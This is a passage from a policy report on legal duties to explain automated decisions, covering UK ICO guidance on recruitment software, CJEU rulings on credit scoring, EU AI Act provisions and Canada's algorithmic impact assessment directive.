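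Candidates generally knew that a tool was involved because they had to use it, but most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed added little. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the same report, employers often gave a general description of the tool, a reference to another company's privacy policy, or both. Many did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not told candidates about the logic or likely consequences of those decisions, or set up the safeguards the law requires for them. The ICO thought that many of these employers were in fact making solely automated decisions.

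An employer can believe that people make its hiring decisions when software makes most of them. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. Suppose that all 10,000 take it, that recruiters interview the top 500, and that the system emails a refusal to the other 9,500 (these further figures are invented). The company's managers see recruiters reading files, running interviews and arguing over offers, and conclude that people make the decisions. That is true for the 500 candidates interviewed, but the software's score alone decided the other 9,500 applications.

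Correcting this would take about 790 hours, or 21 weeks for one full-time person, if a recruiter spent five minutes on each of the 9,500 before the refusal went out. The company bought the tool to avoid that work. The ICO expects employers that want to stay outside the rules on automated decisions to involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate at every stage. It found that this expectation conflicted with efficiency most noticeably when employers were rejecting people.

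The boundary is also hard to see, and an HR manager without legal advice could easily misjudge it in either direction. Some employers began with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. In the ICO's view, an automatic rejection at this point does not count as a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. So the safeguards cover an applicant the software rejects for a low personality score, but not one it rejects for lacking a certificate.

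The evidence has weaknesses, most of which the ICO acknowledges. The employers volunteered, so they may have been more careful than average, and the ICO says its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. It uses words such as "many" and "most" instead of percentages. It examined how employers ran their processes but did not follow what happened to candidates. Even so, the ICO based its findings on its own reading of the information employers gave candidates, and those findings agree with what its auditors had found among suppliers.

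### Guidance that an organisation must first recognise as relevant

A framework can help an organisation only if somebody there realises it applies. The legal duty to explain an automated decision depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved, and many employers got that question wrong because they misunderstood the requirement. Baldwin argues that negotiating over principles suits firms that already know what they should do, which these employers did not.

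However, misunderstanding the law does not fully account for the poor explanations. The 2020 guidance also covers AI that supports a human decision, so it recommended explaining results to candidates even if an employer sincerely believed its software only advised recruiters. These employers either did not know about the guidance or treated it as optional. The ICO's findings do not show which, but both are plausible, the first because of the Ipsos interviews and the second because the guidance has no legal force.

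The remedy depends on why employers did not follow the guidance. If they had not heard of it, the ICO could shorten it and promote it through trade bodies, suppliers and professional associations. Their ignorance would not justify giving the guidance legal force, because employers can be just as unaware of a statutory code. If they had read the guidance and ignored it, legal force would matter a good deal.

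A rule could instead require employers to give a reason with every rejection, however they reached it. Employers would always know when the duty applied, and it would not depend on whether a human was involved in the decision. But the rule would be too broad, since a café owner who read three CVs and hired one person would have to write to the other two with reasons.

### What the 2025 Act changed

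Parliament was changing the underlying law while the ICO was talking to employers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and from 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D (Rijo, 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). The old article in effect prohibited solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or another law allowed it. Those restrictions now apply only where the decision relies at least partly on special category data, which is sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may automate other decisions if they provide safeguards.

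The new law may remove one reason for employers to avoid saying that they make automated decisions. Under the old law, an employer that admitted this had to show that it was allowed to make such decisions at all, and the ICO thought that consent and contract, the grounds on which many employers relied, were unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. Employers could avoid that problem by describing the software as decision support. Under the new law, employers that admit to automated decisions mostly have to inform candidates and hear their objections, which is less demanding. It is not yet known whether employers will become more candid, because the ICO finished gathering its evidence before the new articles took effect.

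The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft released for consultation on 31 March 2026, sets out how the ICO interprets the new articles. The safeguards are to give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention, and let them contest the outcome. The draft has sections on what counts as a decision, when a decision is "solely" automated and when it is significant, the points employers had misjudged. A token sign-off does not count as meaningful human involvement, because somebody has to review the case actively before the decision takes effect. In the invented example above, a recruiter who clicked "approve" on a list of 9,500 refusals would not meet that requirement.

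The draft is also more definite about explanations. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, another chapter of the recruitment report, says candidates should receive information when the employer first collects their data, when they ask for a copy of it, and when the employer makes an automated decision. The information need not be complex or help anyone game the system. At the third point, the draft calls for information about the actual outcome and "the specific aspects of their case that influenced it", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough.

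That would end the practice the ICO saw most often, in which employers gave a general description of the tool as the explanation of a refusal. An outsider could check this by reading a sample of letters. The quoted wording leaves open how many aspects of the case an employer must mention, so the two lenders in the earlier example, one listing three factors and the other naming only debt, could probably both claim to comply. Personality assessments raise a different problem, because a rejected candidate who learns that she scored poorly for "conscientiousness" has an individual explanation, and perhaps grounds for contesting the decision, but little idea what to do before her next application. The ICO's research on public attitudes found that people were generally comfortable with software filtering CVs but warier of online behavioural assessments.

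### What the ICO expects its guidance to achieve

Alongside the draft, the ICO published *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the likely costs and benefits. It is useful for judging frameworks in general because the regulator had to separate the effects of its advice from those of the law behind it.

The ICO compared four options for guidance and rated each red, amber or green on five criteria. The first made only the changes that the Act required. The second updated the guidance on the UK GDPR but left out law enforcement. The third covered both the UK GDPR and law enforcement and clarified the main concepts. The fourth added a review of technical and organisational measures that could help with compliance, along with detailed direction on the stages of automation and on which of them involve people meaningfully. The third and fourth options each earned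 four green ratings, but the ICO chose the third because the fourth would take longer, cost more and be harder for small organisations to put into practice. The fourth would have given the most detail on which stages involve people meaningfully, the question that employers in the ICO's own study had found hardest. The ICO described the third option as an interim measure that it could refine when it wrote the statutory code.

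The cost of reading the draft comes to £111 per organisation. The ICO assumed that a manager reads its 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which takes 3 hours and 10 minutes, and that the manager's time costs £35 an hour, including 22% on top of wages:

3 hours 10 minutes × £35 ≈ £111

The ICO calls this a conservative lower bound, because in a large organisation several teams will need to read the text. It also estimated that 44,000 UK businesses make automated decisions, so one reading each would cost about £4.9 million in total. In Kaplow's terms, this is part of the cost of finding out what a principle requires. It excludes the harder and more expensive work of deciding whether a particular hiring process falls within the rules and changing it if so.

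The ICO's own work casts doubt on the figure of 44,000, which comes from a government survey in which 1% of businesses said they used automated decision-making. The ICO suggests the true figure is low because many organisations describe their systems as decision support and keep people involved. But *Recruitment rewired*, published at about the same time, found that employers who described their tools that way were often likely to be wrong. Surveys of human oversight also rely on organisations' own accounts. The ICO cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. If the employers the ICO interviewed are any guide, some of the 84% do less checking than they think.

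The ICO then estimated how far each expected effect would come from the guidance and how far from the law:

| Expected effect | Share the ICO attributes to the guidance | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading and understanding the text | High | The cost would not exist without the guidance |
| More certainty about the rules | High | The guidance clarifies the main concepts |
| Less need for outside legal advice | Medium | The guidance adds practical detail to the clearer concepts |
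| Cost of changing processes, contracts and documents | Low | Most of it comes from the legislation |
| Continuing costs, such as fairness tests and handling requests | Low | These are existing legal duties |
| More public trust and less harm to individuals | Low | These depend mainly on how organisations apply the law |

By the ICO's estimate, guidance mainly makes organisations more certain, and does much less by itself to protect the people they make decisions about. These ratings are predictions, but the low rating for reduced harm is more believable because the ICO has an interest in showing that its work is worthwhile. The ICO also counts a saving of £4.7 million a year in legal fees as a benefit of the guidance, but explains in a footnote that the saving comes from the Act.

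The benefits that the ICO rates most highly also go to organisations that already know they need guidance. The ICO reports that around half of organisations using automated decision-making in 2024 found the lack of regulatory clarity a challenge, and those organisations have a reason to spend three hours on the draft. An employer that thinks its software only assists recruiters has no such reason, but its candidates are the ones who currently receive no information about the software's logic.

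The ICO plans to monitor the effects of the final guidance, but when it published the assessment it had not yet decided how. *Recruitment rewired* could provide a rough baseline. If the ICO returned to the same employers in two years and read their refusal letters, it would learn more than it did from its 56 consultees in 2021, but it would still struggle to separate the effect of the guidance from the effects of the Act and of its own scrutiny.

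### The statutory code

According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, ministers then made regulations on 16 April 2026 requiring the Information Commissioner to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, and the regulations came into force on 12 May. The code must include guidance on children's data, and an expert panel will review it before it goes to Parliament.

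The regulations place a duty on the Commissioner, not on businesses. The code's legal weight will lie between guidance and a rule. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when enforcing the law. The minister responsible, Ian Murray, described such codes to a parliamentary committee as "authoritative, non-binding guidance", in a letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Both descriptions are accurate, because an employer would not break the law simply by departing from the code, but it would have to explain to a judge or the regulator how it had otherwise met its duties. The underlying law already allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,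 whichever is higher.

A code would therefore change how binding the text is, one of the four dimensions on which frameworks differ. It would still cover every sector. The regulations barely specify how detailed the code should be. Murray told the committee that the government had kept them general, without even defining AI, so that the ICO could decide what to include. In *Our plan of action*, which covers 2025/26, the ICO promised practical guidance in the code on transparency and explainability, bias and discrimination, and rights and redress. It could keep that promise with another broad method like the one in the 2020 guidance, or with detailed requirements for a few common decisions, including job rejections.

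A code might also reach employers that guidance did not. Solicitors, insurers and suppliers of recruitment software have more reason to learn a text that a court must consider, and small businesses told Ipsos that outside advisers often prompted them to act. This is speculation, since nobody has yet seen the code. The code's reach would also depend on enforcement. The ICO has said it will hold employers to account if they fail to respect people's information rights, but *Recruitment rewired* names no employer and calls on all of them to improve.

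### Where things stand in December 2026

The ICO planned to consult on the draft guidance by autumn 2025, postponed the consultation to winter, and eventually held it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer, but the ICO's *Technology* page listed the guidance as "drafting", with a date of winter 2026. In August, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* that the ICO was still preparing the code and was scoping research on children to inform it.

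In October the regulator opened another call for evidence, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It ran until 20 November and will also feed into the code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The regulator has meanwhile become a new legal body, the Information Commission, although it still uses the initials ICO (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK Report November 2026*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, described both the regulator's work on automated decisions and the code as forthcoming.

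Neither the final guidance nor a draft code had appeared by early December, and Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect before 2027. Articles 22A to 22D already apply, so a candidate rejected by software has a right to information about that decision. An employer deciding what to send her can work from the March draft, which may still change, and the 2020 guidance, which the ICO listed in October among the existing texts it is building on.

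## The European Union's general right to an explanation

The legal duties behind the UK's 2020 guidance come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It binds banks, employers, hospitals and government offices alike. Violations can bring large fines, such as the €825 million fine Uber received in 2026 over automated decisions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The GDPR's duty to explain such decisions rests on one short phrase, and courts have spent years working out what it means.

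### What the Regulation requires

An organisation that makes automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. Articles 13, 14 and 15 all set out this duty in the same words. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somebody else. Article 15 lets the person ask for the information, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, easy to understand and in plain language.

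The decisions in question are defined by Article 22, which gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on interpreting EU law, treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if another law permits them. The article that the UK replaced in February 2026 had the same exceptions. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

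### Why scholars disagreed

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the Regulation's preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to an explanation, only a right to be informed. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles instead worked from the Regulation's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

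The sceptics' case was helped by the timing of the Article 13 information, which an organisation owes when it collects the data. It has not yet decided anything, so it can only give a general explanation. Article 15 uses the same words, and if they mean the same thing there, a refused borrower who asks afterwards would also get only a general explanation. But Article 22 lets people contest a decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it. This suggests that they should get an individual explanation.

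A second disagreement was about which decisions the duty covers. Organisations must provide the information "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22. A narrow reading limits the duty to fully automated decisions with serious effects, while a broad reading treats these as only the clearest examples of the decisions it covers. The English text leans towards the narrow reading and the Swedish, Polish and Finnish texts towards the broad one, although all the language versions have equal authority.

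### SCHUFA: who makes the decision

The CJEU first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). To predict whether someone will repay, SCHUFA compares them with people who had similar characteristics. It passes the resulting scores to lenders and other clients.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about the information, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden,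 which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU found that the three conditions in Article 22 were met. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, and that SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

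The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get the explanation they were entitled to. SCHUFA would owe none because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

SCHUFA's duties therefore depend on what its clients do. They are clear when banks refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but much less clear when a bank refuses 60% of those applicants or combines the score with its own view of their income. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided an exemption for this kind of scoring.

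The reasoning is not specific to credit. A company that scores job candidates could be in SCHUFA's position if employers reject almost everyone to whom it gives a low score.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling settled who might owe an explanation but not what it should contain. That question came before the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor.

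The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order on trade secrecy grounds and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. Vienna's city council still declined to enforce the judgment, saying the company had already done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new.

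CK went back to court, and the judge in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert said this included at least the data about CK used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company should also list the scores it had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether "meaningful information" required this much disclosure.

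The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it reached in their case. The court reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

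A company does not meet this duty by sending a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because none of these is concise or intelligible. Having a complicated system is no excuse. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

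The expert's list would have let a statistician check the score, while the CJEU wanted an explanation that a customer could follow. CK needed both, because the company's account of her credit appeared to be wrong. The CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the good rating it had reported to her differed from the bad one that led to the refusal. But she would have to take that explanation largely on trust unless a regulator or court investigated it.

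A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, can no longer simply refuse to give one. It must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

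In Kaplow's terms, the CJEU stopped national lawmakers from replacing a principle with a rule. The burden of working out what the principle requires therefore falls on the parties and courts in each dispute. CK's case was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after CK first won in court.

### The refused loan under the rulings

Suppose the lender in the earlier example automatically refuses its applicant because her score of 18% is above the 12% cut-off. If she asks why, a letter that mentions only an automated model trained on past loans would not be an adequate explanation, because she could not tell which of her data mattered. Sending her the model itself would also be inadequate.

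The lender could follow the CJEU's suggestion and tell her how a change in her data would have altered the result. If the model simply adds up the points, there are six ways to do so by removing one or two of the factors that counted against her:

| Factor removed | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 13% | Refused |
| Missed payment | 14% | Refused |
| Short credit history | 15% | Refused |
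| Debt and missed payment | 9% | Accepted |
| Debt and short credit history | 10% | Accepted |
| Missed payment and short credit history | 11% | Accepted |

All six lines are true, and the CJEU did not say which the lender should choose. If the missed payment on her record is a mistake, the second line is the most useful, because it tells her that correcting the mistake alone would not be enough. If she wants to apply again next year, she needs the fifth, since she can pay off debt and her credit history will lengthen by itself. The CJEU tied the right to contesting decisions and did not mention helping people succeed next time, so a lender that sent only the fourth line would have a reasonable defence.

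She is worse off if the score came from a credit agency. The agency knows how much her debt added to the score but may not know the lender's cut-off, and the lender doesn't know how the agency built the score. The SCHUFA ruling lets her ask the agency, but she also needs the lender's cut-off to discover that she must remove two factors.

The CJEU has also not settled whether a lender must reveal its cut-off or the weight of each factor. It has not considered whether the output of a post-hoc explanation tool, which only approximates a model, can qualify as an account of the principles "actually applied".

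### What German courts made of it

National courts have to apply these rulings, and German courts were slow to change their approach. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, a commentary on German rulings about SCHUFA, Janal (2026) complained that the civil courts had mostly continued with "business as usual", using new arguments to defend their old position.

Three weeks later, on 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the court in Dresden for a new hearing. However, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ruling also set limits on SCHUFA. If a score really determined whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated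 each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers.

The types of data are broad, such as past payment defaults, use of credit, and length of credit history. From an explanation in this form, the refused applicant would learn that her debt counted most and her short credit history least. She would not learn that dealing with one factor was not enough, which the counterfactual suggested by the CJEU could have shown her. The claimants did not get their explanations in October. They must rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague, and the Dresden court must examine each score separately. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

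### What insurers told customers who asked

Most people who use the right will send an email and read the reply, without ever going to court. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) tested such requests with seven insurers that together held 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market. Customers asked each company how it set their premium. Researchers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland then helped extend the test to 26 insurers in five countries.

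Each insurer received one request, sent between December 2018 and May 2021 by a real customer who was usually a colleague or acquaintance of the researchers. The requests cited Article 15 and asked for an explanation in a suitable form, such as formulas or a description. The researchers did not disclose their involvement, because an insurer that knew about the study might have taken more trouble over its reply.

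| What the insurer did | Number of insurers |
|---|---|
| Did not reply | 2 |
| Replied but named no factor behind the price | 3 |
| Named factors without describing how it used them | 17 |
| Described how it used at least one factor | 4 |

Most insurers mentioned factors such as address, age and home size. One of the better answers listed what might raise the premium, such as living in an area with more claims, and what might lower it, such as years without a claim. Two Danish insurers gave the exact price reductions they had applied. None of the 26 gave an account that looked complete.

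Some insurers denied that the right applied. A Finnish company wrote that pricing was "not a decision, but an offer", another said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish one said its software played a supporting role. These answers resemble those of the British employers who did not think they were automating decisions, although some of the insurers may well have been right. A home insurance price may not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, in which case the insurers told their customers more than the law required.

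The researchers could identify only three insurers that had clearly broken the law, all by replying late or not at all. They could not judge the content of any answer inadequate from the GDPR's wording alone. The duty bound every company in the study, but it failed the checking test.

A smaller German study observed 12 people in spring 2021 as they found out how to make the same kind of request and sent it to their household insurers, 11 companies in all. Nine companies replied within a month, and one took more than four months. One never replied, and when its customer telephoned, she learned that nobody read the mailbox for data protection requests. Another insurer sent a consent form for advertising. Two customers of one company sent identical requests and received different answers. The best reply listed every factor, some with percentages, so the customer could see what might reduce her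 premium.

Both studies are small, and the German one was meant to identify design problems, not to measure how common they are. Their requests also predate the CJEU's rulings, so they show what companies did when they had only the legal text to follow. In both studies, several companies claimed trade secrecy. The rulings leave less scope for that, but they do not help when nobody reads the mailbox a request is sent to.

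### What the AI Act adds

In 2024 the EU adopted a second law that covers many sectors, the AI Act. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job candidates. Two of its articles concern explanations.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the results, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model would receive this information, but its loan applicants would not.

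Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk system can ask the organisation that made it to explain "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that this is the only rule in the Act aimed at consumers. They interpret it as a fallback for decisions that AI influences but the GDPR does not cover.

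Article 86 covers decisions that are not solely automated, so an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter make the final choice from the software's scores. Employers therefore do not have to work out whether a decision was solely automated, which is the question British employers most often got wrong. But "main elements" is as open to interpretation as "logic involved", and the Act does not explain how the two differ.

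Lenders have a third duty, under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. The four provisions compare as follows:

| Provision | Who explains to whom | When it applies | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation or scoring agency, to the person | Solely automated decision with significant effects | The logic involved, its significance and consequences |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to the organisation using the system | Any high-risk system | How to interpret and use the results |
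| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation, to the person | Significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender, to the borrower | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks, and the effects on the decision |

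Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, should make Article 13 more specific. Under EU law, a developer that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. This presumption applies to how developers build and document systems but not to Article 86, so a bank has no officially approved form of explanation to give a refused borrower. Courts will probably define the "main elements" of a decision, as they did the GDPR's phrase.

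The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that June. The Commission had originally proposed that it could start them early if adequate compliance tools were ready, according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The final text instead sets fixed dates, which Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

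It is less certain when people can begin to rely on Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Article 13 but not Article 86, which suggests that the right to an explanation already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the section that defines them is postponed. A borrower who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would first have to establish that it applies despite that postponement.

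### A proposal for a credit layer

The credit directive covers one sector but is hardly more detailed than the GDPR, since it asks for a "clear and comprehensible explanation". *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a policy letter from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, argues that the credit sector needs an institution to make such rights workable.

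Bauer and colleagues argue that different post-hoc explanation tools, or the same tool with different comparison data, can give different reasons for the same loan refusal. A lender can therefore pick the explanation it prefers, perhaps one that stresses the borrower's own conduct and plays down a factor that stands in for ethnicity, and the borrower cannot detect this. The law also creates a conflict, because a good explanation may require personal data from past borrowers that the lender is not clearly allowed to reuse for that purpose. Bauer and colleagues expect lenders to respond by disclosing as little as possible, simplifying their models or lending to a narrower range of people.

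One proposal would have accredited intermediaries examine lenders' models in secure computing environments and write two kinds of report. The consumer's report would list what contributed to the result, describe realistic changes that could have altered it, and state how uncertain the explanation is. The supervisor's report would show which factors the model relies on overall, how stable the explanations are, and how different groups fare. The lender would remain accountable for its decisions.

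The Austrian case supports the idea. Years after the refusal, a court-appointed expert had to list what CK would need to check her score. An intermediary could examine a model once, before anyone complains, and spread the cost over thousands of refusals. Kaplow's reasoning favours settling matters in advance in that situation. The requirement for realistic changes would also steer the lender in the example towards the fifth line of the table, whereas the CJEU's suggestion would not.

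Nobody has tried the scheme, however, and the policy letter contains no estimate of its cost. If lenders paid the intermediaries, the intermediaries would have a reason to please them. Bauer and colleagues would forbid a firm from both designing and certifying a client's model, and would closely monitor any firm that depended on a few large clients. They accept that certification can become a mere licence if the testing standards are weak. A lender with a simple points-based model hardly needs an intermediary, since it can work out the table above itself.

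The case for a separate credit layer is also stronger for some parts of the scheme than for others. Unstable explanations and trade secrets are equally a problem in hiring, so accreditation and secure access could serve several sectors. The content of the reports is harder to share across sectors, because the changes a borrower can realistically make differ from those open to someone who failed a personality test. Banks also have a supervisor with the staff to read a technical report, and most employers do not.

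A sector text can also help companies avoid explaining their decisions. One insurer in the German study answered a customer by citing an article of the industry's code of conduct, which she had to find herself and which was the wrong one. Under the CJEU's ruling, a member state cannot decide in advance how to weigh secrecy against access, so a national regulator could prescribe a standard report as the minimum an applicant receives, but not the maximum.

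## Explanation duties for government bodies in Canada and the UK

A government can give its own departments more detailed instructions than it usually gives private companies, because it employs the people who have to follow them. Canada and the UK have both done this for automated systems. Their frameworks cover many areas, including visas, tax and welfare, but specify the documents that officials must produce.

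### Canada's directive

Canada launched the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in March 2019. The Secretariat is the department that supports the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the federal government runs. The directive is an internal order that binds federal departments but not provinces or companies. New systems have had to comply since April 2020.

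The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so officials do not have to work out whether a person was meaningfully involved, a question that British employers often got wrong. The directive applies when a system helps make a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It makes one official responsible, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme.

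Before using a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The level determines what the department must tell people and how closely others must check the system.

### How answers become a level

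The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. Officials collect risk points in six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
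| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A department can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation, such as consulting affected groups, checking data quality and setting up a way to appeal. If it earns at least 62 of these points (80%), it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

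A hypothetical system with a risk score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%. The system then moves to Level II, where software may decide alone, even though the decision matters just as much to the person affected.

The Secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, not knowing the answer therefore makes a system look safer.

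### What each level requires

The main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive were:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | As Level II, plus a published account of how the system works | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Individual explanation with every refusal, plus a published general one | As Level II | As Level II |
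| Human role | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Special approval | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

An individual explanation had to describe in plain language the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria and how the system applied them, the output and any information needed to interpret it, and the reasons for the decision, including the main factors. It also had to mention any way to challenge the decision.

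If a federal loan programme used the model from the earlier example and refused the applicant who scored 18%, its letter would have to give her the score and probably the 12% cut-off, because the score means little without it. Neither the ICO's guidance nor the CJEU's rulings clearly require a lender to reveal the cut-off.

The directive became this specific over time. In a consultation document for its third review, the Government of Canada (2023) listed "meaningful explanations" among the things the directive ensured. The Treasury Board added measures on explanation in April 2023, and the amended text contains the five headings. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar move from general to specific requirements for frontier AI. Canada could make these changes fairly easily because the directive provides for a review every two years and the Treasury Board can amend it without legislation.

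### From questionnaire to notice

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two similar tools to process applications for work permit extensions and post-graduation work permits, both covered in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). The tools follow rules written by staff and use no machine learning. They approve the eligibility of routine applicants and sort the rest by complexity for officers to assess. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer makes every final decision.

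The tools scored 52 risk points on an earlier version of the questionnaire:

| Area | Points | Main sources of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | Very high stakes (4), public scrutiny (3), poor service without the tools (2) |
| Algorithm | 0 | Neither a trade secret nor hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | Immigration services |
| Impact | 20 | Use of judgement (4), use by a different team from the developers (4) |
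| Data | 22 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4) |

That put the tools at Level II. Their 35 mitigation points were just too few for the deduction. PSPC, the department that handles public servants' pay, used the same version to assess a pay-processing assistant in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*. The assistant had 37 points, which cut its score from 54 to 46, and it was also at Level II.

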